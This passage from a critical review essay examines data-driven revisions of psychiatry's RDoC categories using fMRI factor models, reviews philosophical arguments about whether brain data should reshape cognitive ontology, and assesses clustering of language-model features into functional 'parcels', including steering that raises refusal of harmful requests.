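The data-driven bifactor model had the best RMSEA and CFI, but none of these models fits well. Statisticians usually want an RMSEA below about 0.08 and a CFI of at least 0.90. Quah and colleagues acknowledge that the overall fit "was not optimal".

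Adding a general factor to RDoC while keeping the experts' domains raised the CFI from 0.495 to 0.582. Replacing the domains as well raised it to 0.633, so more than half of the total improvement came from the general factor alone. Some of the second increase may come from having eight specific factors instead of five.

The AIC column seems to contradict this, since the data-driven model without a general factor has the lowest score. Added complexity can't explain the bifactor model's higher score, although Quah and colleagues conclude that the general factor adds a lot of it. AIC adds two points per parameter, and the difference between AIC and a related score, BIC, implies that the bifactor model had only about 15 more parameters. Those would add about 30 points, but its AIC is 2,108 points higher. The model without a general factor also seems to have about 95 parameters, when 37 maps and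 eight correlated factors would need at least 102. It probably left out a few maps that had no strong loading on any specific factor, in which case its AIC isn't comparable with the others.

The published p-values are all below 0.001, but they come from treating thousands of resampled copies of the same data as separate observations, which would make almost any difference significant. The 95% intervals in the revised preprint are more useful. For RMSEA, they run from 0.183 to 0.194 for the data-driven bifactor model and from 0.212 to 0.222 for the RDoC domains alone.

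On the held-out maps, which are a fairer test, the data-driven bifactor model had a CFI of 0.484, against 0.426 for RDoC's domains. The published version also tested RDoC with a general factor. That model tied with the data-driven bifactor model on AIC but did worse on the other measures. The data-driven model without a general factor did unexpectedly badly.

The last test used 36 maps that the researchers rebuilt from Neurosynth's coordinates. The data-driven factors again fit better than RDoC's domains, but their CFI was only 0.303, against 0.130 for RDoC. Nearly half of the resampled models gave impossible solutions, so the test adds little evidence.

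### Splitting cognitive systems

The maps give RDoC's domains some support. In the RDoC model without a general factor, 32 of the 37 maps loaded strongly on the domain the researchers had assigned them to. The exceptions were four cognitive maps and one positive valence map.

Sensorimotor maps were the most uniform and loaded heavily on a single data-driven factor. Positive valence and social maps loaded mainly on a few factors. Cognitive maps loaded on many, with separate factors for attention, working memory, semantic processing and theory of mind (working out what other people think). Quah and colleagues suggest making these separate domains.

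Most of the split in cognitive systems reproduces the experts' own second level, because RDoC already lists attention, working memory and language as separate constructs within that domain. The scans support promoting those constructs to domains, but they don't show that the experts picked the wrong constructs. Theory of mind fits this pattern less well, because RDoC puts the understanding of other people's mental states under social processes.

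The article is inconsistent about negative valence. Its results section reports strong loadings spread over several factors, but its discussion reports no strong loadings on any factor. Either result would count against treating negative valence as one compact domain, but the two would suggest different revisions to the domain.

### Testing individual brains

A group average can contain a pattern that few individuals have. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, by Quah, Madsen and colleagues, therefore fitted separate models to each of 741 people from the Human Connectome Project. The project scanned healthy young adults doing the same seven tasks, and each person had 24 maps. The researchers divided the people into groups of 412 and 329, with no relatives within either group.

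In the larger group, the data-driven bifactor models had an average CFI of 0.789, compared with 0.613 for RDoC, and an average RMSEA of 0.159, compared with 0.207. The ranking was the same in the smaller group. When the researchers applied factors from one group to the other, the data-driven models still performed better on every measure.

That last test is less strict than it looks, because it gave the data-driven model more freedom than the RDoC model. The RDoC model used the same assignment of tasks to domains for everyone. The data-driven model's factors came from the other group, but the assignment of maps to those factors was based on each new person's own maps. It also had a general factor, which the RDoC model in this comparison lacked.

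Individuals had different numbers of specific factors, so the researchers clustered the factors by their brain maps. They found four clusters in the larger group and five in the smaller one, because one of the four had split in two. The average maps of the other three clusters were nearly identical across groups, with correlations above 0.99. This reproducibility is impressive and shows that the patterns are stable across people. But all the participants did the same tasks in the same project, so the patterns might differ with other tasks.

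The clusters are also hard to interpret as mental functions. For example, one combines prefrontal and visual regions, and another combines parts of the temporal lobes with deep brain structures.

To test whether the patterns relate to behaviour, Quah and colleagues measured how closely each of 962 people's average activity resembled two of the cluster maps. People whose activity was closer to one map were more accurate at the working-memory task, and people whose activity was closer to the other were more accurate at a reasoning task. Based on the reported statistics, these links account for only about 1.5% and 0.8% of the variation in accuracy. The strongest link in the main analysis accounts for nearly 4% of the variation in a reasoning score that rises when people answer accurately but slowly. The researchers acknowledge that response times could confound this link.

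They also drew a network that placed similar brain maps close together, and found that the data-driven clusters divided it more cleanly than RDoC's domains did. This was almost bound to happen, because they assigned maps to clusters by similarity of brain activity but to domains by task.

*Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, a later version of the work by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, added a dataset of healthy people and people with ADHD, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. How closely a person's brain activation resembled the data-driven patterns was related to the severity of their symptoms, while resemblance to RDoC's patterns had a weaker relationship or none. This result matters more for psychiatry than a better CFI. The researchers also modelled behavioural measures directly. In these models, the data-driven approach beat RDoC in both datasets, but only one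 dataset favoured including a general factor.

### What is the general factor?

Much of the general factor could reflect looking at a screen and responding, rather than effort, attention or some basic process that all thinking requires. In the group-level study, all but two of the 37 maps loaded on the factor, and the two exceptions came from people pressing a button when they heard a sound. Most of the other tasks used pictures or text, and the factor was strongest in visual and motor regions. Quah and colleagues accept that it probably mixes visual activity with something more general.

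In the individual-level study, the factor was high in visual regions and in a network that directs attention, but low in motor and auditory regions. Motor regions were therefore at opposite ends of the two "general" factors. Even a factor shared by every task in a dataset can change when researchers choose different tasks. Comparing tasks that use sound, touch and pictures, at several levels of difficulty, would help separate the effects of effort from those of vision.

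The factors found also depend on which tasks are included. *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (2020) applied factor analysis to maps of 12 tasks and found factors for memory retrieval, speed, reasoning and vocabulary. It found none for reward or social thinking because the tasks didn't test them. With three factors instead of four, speed and vocabulary merged. Quah's group-level study could find social factors because the researchers deliberately included six social maps. In the Connectome data, movement, reward, emotion and social thinking had one task each, so a factor for one of these functions could equally reflect something specific to that task.

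### Comparison with the text-derived domains

In the follow-up, Quah and colleagues label the group-level factors motor, language, attention, theory of mind, reward valuation, working memory, social processing and negative valence. The table compares these with Beam's six domains based on their descriptions, not on a direct comparison of the brain maps.

| Text-derived domain | Closest whole-brain factors |
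|---|---|
| Language | Language |
| Reward | Reward valuation |
| Manipulation | Motor, in part |
| Cognition | Attention and working memory |
| Vision | None, but visual regions are strong in the general factor |
| Memory | No clear match |
| No equivalent | Theory of mind, social processing, negative valence |

The two projects agree most clearly on language and reward. Both projects' results also suggest that RDoC's negative valence domain is too broad. They differ on positive valence. Beam and colleagues thought RDoC might separate it too finely from negative valence and arousal, but it was fairly distinct in the whole-brain maps. They also divide cognition differently. Beam's domain combines the control of thought with some emotion, while Quah's factors split cognition into smaller parts. This could be because only Quah's method lets the categories overlap in the brain.

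### Evidence from other groups

Poldrack is a co-author of Beam's study and both of Quah's, so the agreement between these studies isn't independent confirmation. No other group seems to have repeated Quah's factor analysis on new data. The Brain Dynamics Lab's *Data-driven validation of the NIMH RDoC framework* lists the individual-level study as a 2025 preprint. The lab plans further tests with large datasets such as ABCD, a study of American children.

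In the closest independent work, *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a very different method to the same Connectome tasks. They trained neural networks to fill in hidden parts of people's brain activity during each of 23 task conditions. They then froze the part of a network that encodes the activity and trained a new output stage on 1% of the data from another condition. If the resulting network predicted the second condition well, the two conditions presumably shared some structure.

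The five movement conditions transferred well to one another and much less well to most other conditions, which agrees with Quah's finding that sensorimotor maps form the most uniform domain. But conditions from the same experiment generally transferred well to each other, so shared timing and materials could explain part of this. Xia and colleagues also found that transfer between two conditions could be stronger in one direction than in the other. A correlation between two maps can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

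RDoC does better with other kinds of data. *Psychometric validation of research domain criteria, general health, and clinical-psychosocial parts* (2026) tested a set of measures for the German Center for Mental Health in people with and without psychiatric diagnoses. A model with RDoC's six domains fitted the data very well, and clearly better than a single-factor model. However, the researchers got this fit only after dropping measures that the domains explained poorly and making other adjustments, and a single-factor model is easier to outperform than one with a set of data-driven factors. Still, RDoC is meant to cover behaviour and experience as well as brain activity, so a domain that divides into several brain patterns could still help describe how patients differ.

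## Should brain data overrule psychology's categories?

Beam's domains and Quah's factors both fit brain data better than the experts' categories did. This is a reason to change psychology's categories only if mental functions ought to line up with the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. The simplest expectation is a one-to-one match between mental functions and brain regions. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, calls this a "new phrenology" and examines two responses to its difficulties. One is to accept that functions and regions match many-to-many, and the other is to rethink the functions and brain structures being matched.

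### Revising the list to fit the brain

Revisionists think that psychologists should split, merge or drop a construct that has no selective basis in the brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni don't go this far, since they want psychology and brain data to inform each other. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston made an influential case for revision in 2005, which the philosopher Colin Klein sets out and criticises in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012). According to Klein, their argument starts with part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. This region is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, so one team described its function as "visual word form identification". But Price and Friston found that naming colours, making decisions about objects and reading braille also activate it, so researchers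 can't conclude from activity there that a person was looking at words.

Price and Friston blame the list of functions. They think the region does the same thing in all these tasks, and that psychologists need a more abstract term for it. They suggest "sensorimotor integration", or combining perception with movement. If every task that activates the region requires this function, activity there guarantees that the function is occurring. They also want to remove specific labels like the one for word forms, because they think word recognition comes from several regions working together.

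Klein illustrates the appeal of this idea with the fast Fourier transform, a routine that many computer programs share. An image program uses it to find fine detail that it can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The routine always converts a signal into the frequencies it contains, so one abstract but informative description covers both uses.

Klein objects that many abstract descriptions aren't informative. The pistons in a diesel truck usually drive the wheels, but on trucks with an engine brake they can also compress air to slow the truck down. A description covering both uses would be something like "they speed the truck up, slow it down or keep it steady", which is true of everything under the hood. Sensorimotor integration has the same problem, since nearly all of the cortex does it at some level of description. By Bayes' rule, we can learn very little from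 a scan about a function that almost every task requires.

This doesn't refute Price and Friston in general, because some regions may be more like the Fourier transform than the piston. But it means that a one-to-one match is not enough to justify a new category, because the category also has to rule something out.

### One function, many mechanisms

Conservatives ask why a psychological category should need a selective basis in the brain. Fodor's 1974 argument about the "special sciences", those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology, used money as one example. People have paid with strings of shells, with banknotes and by signing cheques. No useful physical description covers all of these, but economists can still make generalisations about payment. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different mechanisms carry out the same function. If memory is like money,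 we shouldn't drop it as a category just because several mechanisms produce it.

Biologists already use "memory" in this way. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, quote a definition of memory as, roughly, a change inside a system that results from experience and alters the system's later responses. This definition covers both a person who remembers a childhood holiday and a sea slug that has become more sensitive to touch, though the mechanisms in the two cases have little in common.

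But creatures can also behave alike while using different mechanisms. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, but he was watching for small, unconscious movements by the person asking the questions. If we went only by his answers, we would credit him with arithmetic. The difference in mechanism matters because it predicts a difference in behaviour, since Hans should fail when he can't see anyone who knows the answer.

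Francken and colleagues discuss a rule from the philosopher Richard Boyd that handles both examples. Under this rule, scientists split a category whenever they find a difference in function or mechanism that matters for prediction. The rule is a sensible compromise because conservatives can keep a category whose mechanisms differ only in ways that never affect the predictions we care about, and revisionists have a reason to split it when the differences do affect them. The evidence for a split needn't come from neuroscience, since people discovered Hans's method by testing his behaviour.

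Many brain imaging results lack the evidence needed to apply this rule. For example, a 2009 study found that memorising word lists and recalling events from one's own life activate partly different regions. These could be two functions, as a revisionist might say, or two ways of carrying out one function, as a conservative might say. To decide, we would want to know whether ageing, injury or practice affects one kind of remembering and not the other.

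Some apparent cases of multiple realisation may also be mistakes. *Concepts*, a commentary on the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's work, points out that brain activity sometimes varies because researchers wrongly assumed that different tasks measure the same construct. In that case, the variation is evidence for splitting the construct. *Concepts* adds that different pieces of tissue can contain the same type of mechanism, much as two clocks can have the same design. If they do, the brain data give no reason to split the function, because it has only one type of mechanism.

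### The same regions with different partners

Fodor's argument explains how one function could have many mechanisms, but Price and Friston were also worried about regions that serve many functions. In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) argues that such regions are normal. He reasons that evolution often favours putting existing circuits to new uses over building new ones, so a typical region should serve many kinds of task. In 1,469 fMRI experiments covering 11 domains, such as vision, language, emotion and reasoning, the typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the domains.

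Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", a fixed, low-level operation, from its "uses", the mental functions it contributes to. In his account, two functions differ mostly in how the brain combines its circuits. This resembles Price and Friston's view that a region does one thing at some level of description, but Anderson doesn't need to drop the specific functions from psychology's list.

How versatile a brain region looks depends partly on its size. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, report an analysis that first divided the brain into 78 large regions. On average, each was active in 95 tasks from nine domains. The analysis then used 1,054 small regions, and those with enough data were active in an average of just over ten experiments from five domains. Some of this drop is due to having fewer experiments per region,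 since ten experiments drawn at random from 11 equally common domains would cover only about seven. But large regions probably also look versatile because they contain several more specialised ones.

Anderson and Penner-Wilger also tested whether different functions combine the same regions differently. They counted two regions as connected in a domain if its tasks activated them together more often than expected by chance. Suppose memory and emotion both use regions A, B, C and D. In memory tasks the connections are A–B, B–C and C–D, and in emotion tasks they are A–C, A–D and B–D. On the Dice scale, which Beam and colleagues also used, the overlap in regions is 2 × 4 / 8 = 1, but the overlap in connections is 2 × 0 / 6 = 0.

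The real results were less extreme. Across ten domains, the average overlap was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for connections. Random networks of the same size gave 0.50 and 0.14, so different domains share fewer connections and somewhat more regions than expected by chance. This counts against the idea that each function has its own regions, but it is fairly favorable to psychology's broad domains. If language and emotion have different patterns of connections, the brain distinguishes between them, though not by using separate regions.

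Klein similarly thinks we should assign functions to a region only within a context, meaning the network the region is working in at the time. If a region performs some function in one context, we can infer that it performs the same function in a new task that belongs to that context. This permits specific and useful reverse inferences, whereas Price and Friston's approach permits only very general ones.

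It is hard to tell which tasks belong to the same context. Researchers seldom know the network in advance, so they use the task as a stand-in for it, but they disagree about which tasks involve the same function. For example, two teams found that part of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to houses. One assumed that recognising faces and recognising houses are different functions, and took the result as evidence of a specialised face module. The other assumed that both are object recognition, and took the result as a difference in how one process handles different objects. If every small difference between tasks creates a new context, contextualism becomes safe but useless, because nothing learned in one experiment applies to the next.

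Klein proposes checking whether the tasks we call similar activate similar networks. He had earlier found that moral decisions consistently activate a set of regions that people also use to imagine themselves in someone else's position. He concludes that moral reasoning is a special case of this kind of social thinking. In an ontology, this would be a new "is a" link. His conclusion is still a reverse inference, though, and other kinds of thinking may use the same network.

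McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that neither Price and Friston's account nor Klein's works for every region with several functions. This seems likely, because one region might perform a single operation for many purposes, while another contains separate groups of neurons that happen to be close together. A general rule for revising the ontology would treat both regions alike, although only the first gives any reason to look for a shared function.

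### Different lists for different purposes

Pluralists doubt that there is one correct list. Francken and colleagues support this view with two problems about identifying mechanisms. The first is how much detail to include, which also affected Beam's choice between 6, 8 and 22 domains. No two brains are identical cell for cell, so calling two mechanisms "the same" always means ignoring some differences. For example, the brain uses expectations to make sense of unclear images. One theory is that it suppresses the signals it expected, so that only the surprising ones get through, and another is that it sharpens the expected signals. Both mechanisms use prediction to help perception, but they have nearly opposite effects on the expected signals.

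The second problem is deciding where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet won't work without electricity, but we can count the power source either as part of the magnet or as a background condition. Neuroscientists face the same choice when deciding which active regions belong to a memory mechanism and which merely keep it running. Francken and colleagues think the right choice in both cases depends on what we want to explain. They add that categories must still reflect real causes, which rules out some lists.

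*How to build a cognitive ontology*, a recent preprint, sets out a pluralist procedure. Researchers first collect the tasks that psychologists use to measure, say, working memory. They group the tasks in several ways, such as by brain activity, experts' similarity ratings and history. They then combine the groupings, giving more weight to the ones that matter for their purpose. They name the resulting groups only after testing them in use. In a made-up example, working memory splits into keeping information in mind and manipulating it.

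The preprint leaves the method of setting the weights to future research, but the weights could decide the whole dispute. Giving all the weight to brain activity produces the revisionist's list, while giving it none produces a list that no brain scan could change. Researchers therefore need to test the list in use. If two lists serve the same purpose, such as predicting which patients will develop dementia, one may predict better, and pluralism is no reason to keep the other.

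A realist would object that some groupings of tasks are correct because they match real causes, whatever researchers want them for. The preprint replies that this assumes too much about how mind and brain are related, and that anyone who looks for the correct groupings in the brain will run into the two problems about mechanisms. This reply shows that realists can't read the correct groupings directly from a brain scan, but such groupings may still exist.

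Some philosophers would shift the effort from classifying mental functions to classifying tasks. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists most need a better classification of tasks, because behaviour depends on how people process information for the specific task. Better descriptions of tasks would help, as the trouble with contrasts shows. But psychologists also want to explain why people who do well on one working-memory task tend to do well on others, and a list of tasks can't explain that unless it includes what the tasks have in common.

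Pluralism also makes revising scientific categories less of a threat to everyday talk about the mind. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, thinks everyday psychology is unlikely to match the brain neatly, but that it serves a different purpose from a scientific ontology. Neuroscientists could therefore stop using "attention" as a technical term, and teachers would still have no reason to stop using the word in class.

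### Can the old tasks overturn the old categories?

Psychologists designed most of the tasks in brain imaging databases to measure constructs they already believed in. Data from those tasks may therefore be unable to show that the constructs are wrong.

Francken and colleagues describe this circularity in detail. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see something, such as a face, unless they also get a signal to stop. In the Simon task, they might have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right, which slows them down. Psychologists say that both tasks measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, but the Simon task might mainly involve choosing between responses. We could compare brain activity to see whether the tasks use the same mechanism, but we would have to decide which differences between mechanisms matter. That decision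 depends on our idea of response inhibition, which comes from tasks like these.

They conclude that the circle "speaks strongly against" rebuilding psychology from the brain up. However, they don't think it is vicious, because researchers can return to the start with better tasks. They compare this to the history of measuring temperature. People started with the feeling of heat, which is unreliable, and developed instruments that eventually let them correct it.

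Data collected under the old labels can also provide evidence against one of them. In a 2010 study that Klein describes, Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues examined four supposed components of cognitive control: working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task switching. They collected BrainMap experiments intended to isolate each component, then tested whether a classifier could use brain activity to tell each pair apart. Most of the components were fairly distinct, but task switching was significantly harder to distinguish from the others, which suggests that it may not be a separate function.

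Brain data can contradict a psychological category because the category implies predictions that may prove false, however firmly researchers believe in it. If task switching is a distinct function, for example, experiments designed to isolate it should produce activation patterns that resemble one another more than they resemble those from working memory experiments.

So the strongest version of the circularity objection is wrong, but a weaker version holds, because this classifier, like the others, could provide evidence against a category but couldn't add a new one. The failure could also be due to a fault in the experiments, in which case task switching could still be real. People who switch between tasks have to remember which rule currently applies, so the experiments may have measured working memory as well. To find out, researchers would need new tasks that vary switching and memory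 load independently.

For the other three components, passing the test is weaker evidence, because a classifier can also learn badly chosen categories.

A related objection applies to the categories an analysis produces rather than those it starts with. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, criticise a later proposal by Anderson to revise constructs using brain activity across many tasks. They argue that it is bound to mistake the mathematical products of methods like factor analysis for real psychological entities. For example, factor analysis of people's heights, weights and shoe sizes would probably give a single factor, which we could call "size". This factor would be a useful summary of the measurements, but we would not infer that the body has an organ that produces it.

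"Bound to" seems too strong, because a researcher can treat a factor as a hypothesis. If the factor predicts how people will perform on new tasks, or what will happen when an injury or drug changes one ability, it starts to look like more than a summary. Without such a test, the objection is right.

### Memory and emotion as a test case

With six domains, Beam's algorithm grouped memory with much of emotion. Whether replacing both with a single function would be a correction depends on why the two look alike in the brain data.

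One possibility is that the measurement is too coarse. In a small region, half the neurons might respond only to remembering and the other half only to emotion. If the active half always fires at a rate of 10 and the other half at 0, the region's average is 5 in both tasks. A scanner that detects only the average would find no difference between memory and emotion, although no neuron takes part in both. Smaller voxels would help if the two groups occupied different places, but if they were thoroughly mixed, researchers would have to record from individual neurons.

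Another possibility is that the experiments used similar materials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that activity in some region is 6 when people see emotional pictures and 2 when they see neutral ones, and that remembering makes no difference. If 80% of memory experiments and 20% of other experiments use emotional pictures, average activity will be 5.2 in the memory experiments and 2.8 in the others. A database would show a strong link between the region and memory that came entirely from the pictures. Researchers could check this by having people either memorise or just look at both kinds of picture, and in this example memorising would not change the region's activity for either kind.

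If the overlap survives both checks, memory and emotion may share a circuit, but that doesn't make them one function. Anderson and Penner-Wilger discuss a similar case. Telling one's fingers apart and representing numbers both activate part of the left frontal lobe, and electrical or magnetic brain stimulation can disrupt both abilities. This is stronger evidence than overlapping activity, because it shows that interfering with the tissue affects both. However, stimulation is also coarse and could disrupt two neighbouring groups of neurons at once. Even if the two abilities do share a circuit, it wouldn't follow that representing numbers is a form of finger awareness.

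| Finding about memory and emotion | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The overlap disappears when researchers control the materials | An artefact of the experiments |
| Different neurons in the same region respond to each | An artefact of coarse measurement |
| The same neurons respond to both, but work with different regions | Neural reuse, with two separate functions |
| The same network serves both, and whatever changes one ability changes the other to match | A correction, merging the two |

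The last finding would be convincing because merging the categories implies a risky prediction. For instance, a drug that dulled people's emotions should also make them worse at remembering a list of neutral words. If it didn't, psychologists would have a good reason to keep the categories separate, however similar the scans looked. Brain injuries that affect one ability and spare the other would also count against merging them, though they wouldn't prove that the two have separate circuits. As Anderson notes, damage can cause specific problems even in a system without specialised parts.

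Neural reuse would call for a smaller revision. An ontology could keep memory and emotion and add an entry for the operation they share, with a "part of" link to each. Identifying that operation is the hard part. Anderson and Penner-Wilger started with a spot that is active in both finger and number tasks, searched 2,603 imaging experiments for other tasks that activate it, and found 80. Many involved putting things in order, holding back a response or generating examples of a category. They suggest that these tasks need, among other things, a way to store items in order, which is specific enough that a new task could disprove it.

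## Do a language model's internal features form functional clusters?

Neuroscientists mostly can't run the checks that would settle whether memory and emotion are one function, because they can't record thousands of chosen neurons in a healthy person or switch them off at will. Researchers can do both with a language model, so several groups have clustered a model's internal parts and tested whether the clusters do anything. They found clusters that are more coherent than expected by chance and that partly recur in other models. It is less clear whether these are the kind of functions a cognitive ontology lists, because many look more like topics.

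### Lobes made of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for something like the lobes of the brain in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which of about 16,000 features from a middle layer were active in each block. They wanted to group features that tend to be active in the same blocks. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables:

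$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second is. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. By chance, both would be active in about 10 blocks, which gives a phi of about zero. If both are active in 50, phi is 0.44.

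An algorithm then divided the features into groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them. When there were two groups, one was active mostly on computer code and mathematics, and the other on English prose. When there were three, the prose group split into one for short texts and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers.

The algorithm did not use the features' directions in the model's activations, so Li and colleagues could test its clusters separately against them. They clustered the features again by direction alone and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels. This rules out chance, but with 16,000 features even a weak relationship would be distinguishable from chance, so the figure is a poor measure of how closely the groupings match.

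The method is close to a topic model, with features in place of words and blocks of text in place of articles. The lobes are also much like topics, since code and mathematics are kinds of text. A model probably needs some different functions to handle them, but it also needs different vocabulary, and either could explain why features are active together within the same 256-token block.

An ontology also needs relations, and the same study suggests how a model might encode them. If the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" has the same direction as the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern", that direction could represent "has the capital". The first search for such patterns found mostly noise. In the model's earliest layer, the main difference between pairs of words reflected word length. After the researchers removed such distractions, pairs with the same relation lined up much better. But their removal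 method needs a list of which pairs share a relation, so it can confirm known relations but not discover new ones.

### How NeuroCogMap builds its parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhongxiang Sun, Haolang Lu and colleagues cluster features by the tasks that activate them. They call each cluster a "parcel", the term neuroscientists use for a patch of cortex, but these parcels have no single location and can include features from many layers.

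Sun and colleagues' main map is also of Gemma 2 2B, but it covers all 26 layers, which have about 426,000 features. The inputs were questions and answers from datasets for testing language models. For each sentence of an answer, they recorded the average activation of every feature. They put these averages in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each feature, then clustered the columns.

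This model read correct answers supplied to it instead of writing its own, so its parcels reflect how it processes correct answers when reading them. A small model could easily have a parcel that responds to correct proofs even if the model can't write a correct proof itself.

Before clustering, the researchers dropped features that were active in fewer than 3% of the sentences. They then ranked the others by selectivity:

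$$G = 1 - \frac{(\text{mean of } |x|)^2}{\text{mean of } x^2}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the feature's activation across sentences. If a feature is equally strong whenever it is active, $G$ is the share of sentences in which it is inactive. $G$ is then 0.5 for a feature active in half the sentences and 0.95 for one active in 5% of them. Sun and colleagues kept the more selective half of the features.

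This filter makes the clusters easier to interpret, but it may remove some of the model's most important functions, much as subtracting one task condition from another removes the activity they share. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also focuses on rarely active features. In preliminary experiments, however, switching off frequently active features made a model's output grammatically and semantically incoherent.

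After compressing the table, the researchers used a variant of k-means. It assigns each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\, d(j,p)$$

Here $z_j$ is feature $j$'s pattern of responses and $\mu_p$ is the average pattern of parcel $p$. Their cosine is 1 if the patterns have the same shape and 0 if they are unrelated. The last term is a small penalty for distance, where $d(j,p)$ is the average number of layers between the feature and the parcel's current members. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.60 with a parcel ten layers away, and 0.55 with a parcel two layers away. The costs are 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47, so the feature joins the nearer parcel even though its responses are slightly more similar to the farther one's.

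To choose the number of parcels, $k$, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and gave each a combined score:

$$C(k) = 0.4\,\text{Gap}(k) + 0.3\,Q(k) + 0.3\,[1 - R(k)]$$

The gap statistic measures how much tighter the clusters are than they would be if the data had no structure. $Q$ is the quality of the parcels' written descriptions, and $R$ is how much the descriptions repeat one another. The researchers rescaled each of the three to run from 0 to 1 over the values of $k$ they tried before combining them. The combined score was highest, at 0.771, with 270 parcels.

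A language model wrote the descriptions and supplied the judgements behind $Q$ and $R$, so more than half of the score depends on how well a language model can describe the parcels. That is a reasonable criterion for a useful map, but it means that the figure of 270 doesn't depend on Gemma alone. 270 is also near the top of the range searched, so a wider search might have found a higher number.

The clusters are fairly stable. When the researchers varied the amount of compression and the number of rounds of clustering, the overlap between two sets of parcels averaged 0.786 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest was 0.642. All these runs used the same autoencoders, though, so they don't test whether the features recur when someone retrains an autoencoder, a question raised in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

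### Do the parcels behave like functions?

Sun and colleagues first checked whether each parcel responds to sentences with similar meanings. They took the ten sentences that activated each parcel most and measured their similarity using another model that turns text into lists of numbers. They repeated the analysis on a larger Gemma model and on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Model | Number of parcels | Similarity within parcels | Similarity between parcels |
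|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 270 | 0.638 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 270 | 0.551 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 0.628 | 0.434 |

For Gemma 2 2B, the reported test statistic is the highest possible with 270 parcels, so every parcel's sentences were more similar to one another than to those of other parcels. However, we would see the same result if the parcels were topics. A group of features that respond to the names of countries would pass the test easily, and the result wouldn't show whether the group retrieves facts about countries or only detects that the text mentions one.

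As a harder test, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of some parcels and a new example, and asked it to predict how strongly each parcel would respond. Across 40 datasets, these predictions were better than when the researchers used random clusters, neurons or lists of keywords. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.210 for the larger Gemma model, compared with 0.150 for the best alternative, and 0.270 for Llama, compared with 0.170. The descriptions therefore contain information about the parcels' activity, but these correlations account for only about 4% of the variation in activity for Gemma and 7% for Llama.

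To compare models, Sun and colleagues paired parcels with similar descriptions and measured how well one parcel's activity predicted its partner's when both models read the same sentences. Predictions were substantially better for these pairs than for random pairs, both between the two Gemma models and between Gemma and Llama. This is encouraging, because parcels with similar descriptions could have behaved quite differently. But random pairs are a weak baseline, because the activity of two geography parcels will match more closely than that of a geography parcel and a law parcel, even if the models process geography differently.

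Interventions should provide the strongest evidence. When the researchers strengthened all of a parcel's features while Gemma answered a question, the answer often became more similar to the parcel's description. Parcels that had this effect more often also tended to change the answers more.

The scoring is biased towards finding an effect. When the researchers tried several intervention strengths, they kept the highest score for each example, and they left out examples where the text didn't change. If an intervention had no real effect, and each attempt were equally likely to raise or lower the similarity, at least one of four independent attempts would still raise it 94% of the time. A fairer test would fix the strength in advance and compare each parcel with a random group of the same number of features.

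Sun and colleagues also suppressed parcels and measured how much less likely the model became to give the correct answer. In Llama, suppressing the parcel most strongly linked to a capability lowered the log probability of the answer's tokens by 1.082, compared with 0.172 for an unrelated parcel. This roughly multiplies each token's probability by 0.34 instead of 0.84. The difference is large, but the researchers had already used the effects of such interventions to decide which parcels to link to which capability, so it is partly a check that the links reflect the data used to make them.

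Steering with parcels can make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Gemma 2 2B refused 38.3% of a set of harmful requests. Strengthening the parcels that were more active during refusals and weakening those that were more active during compliance raised this to 98.6%. The gain in Llama was smaller, from 72.4% to 79.8%. These results show that the chosen features affect refusal, but not that parcels are the right way to group features, since one could pick features by the same contrast without clustering them first.

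Sun and colleagues then used the parcels to predict fMRI activity in people listening to stories. The average correlation in language-related regions was 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative they tried. The parcels that best predicted activity in a brain region also tended to have descriptions similar to that region's functions. The researchers described those functions using Neurosynth maps for 123 Cognitive Atlas terms, so this comparison again depends on how neuroscientists use words like "attention" in imaging papers.

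### Where human categories return

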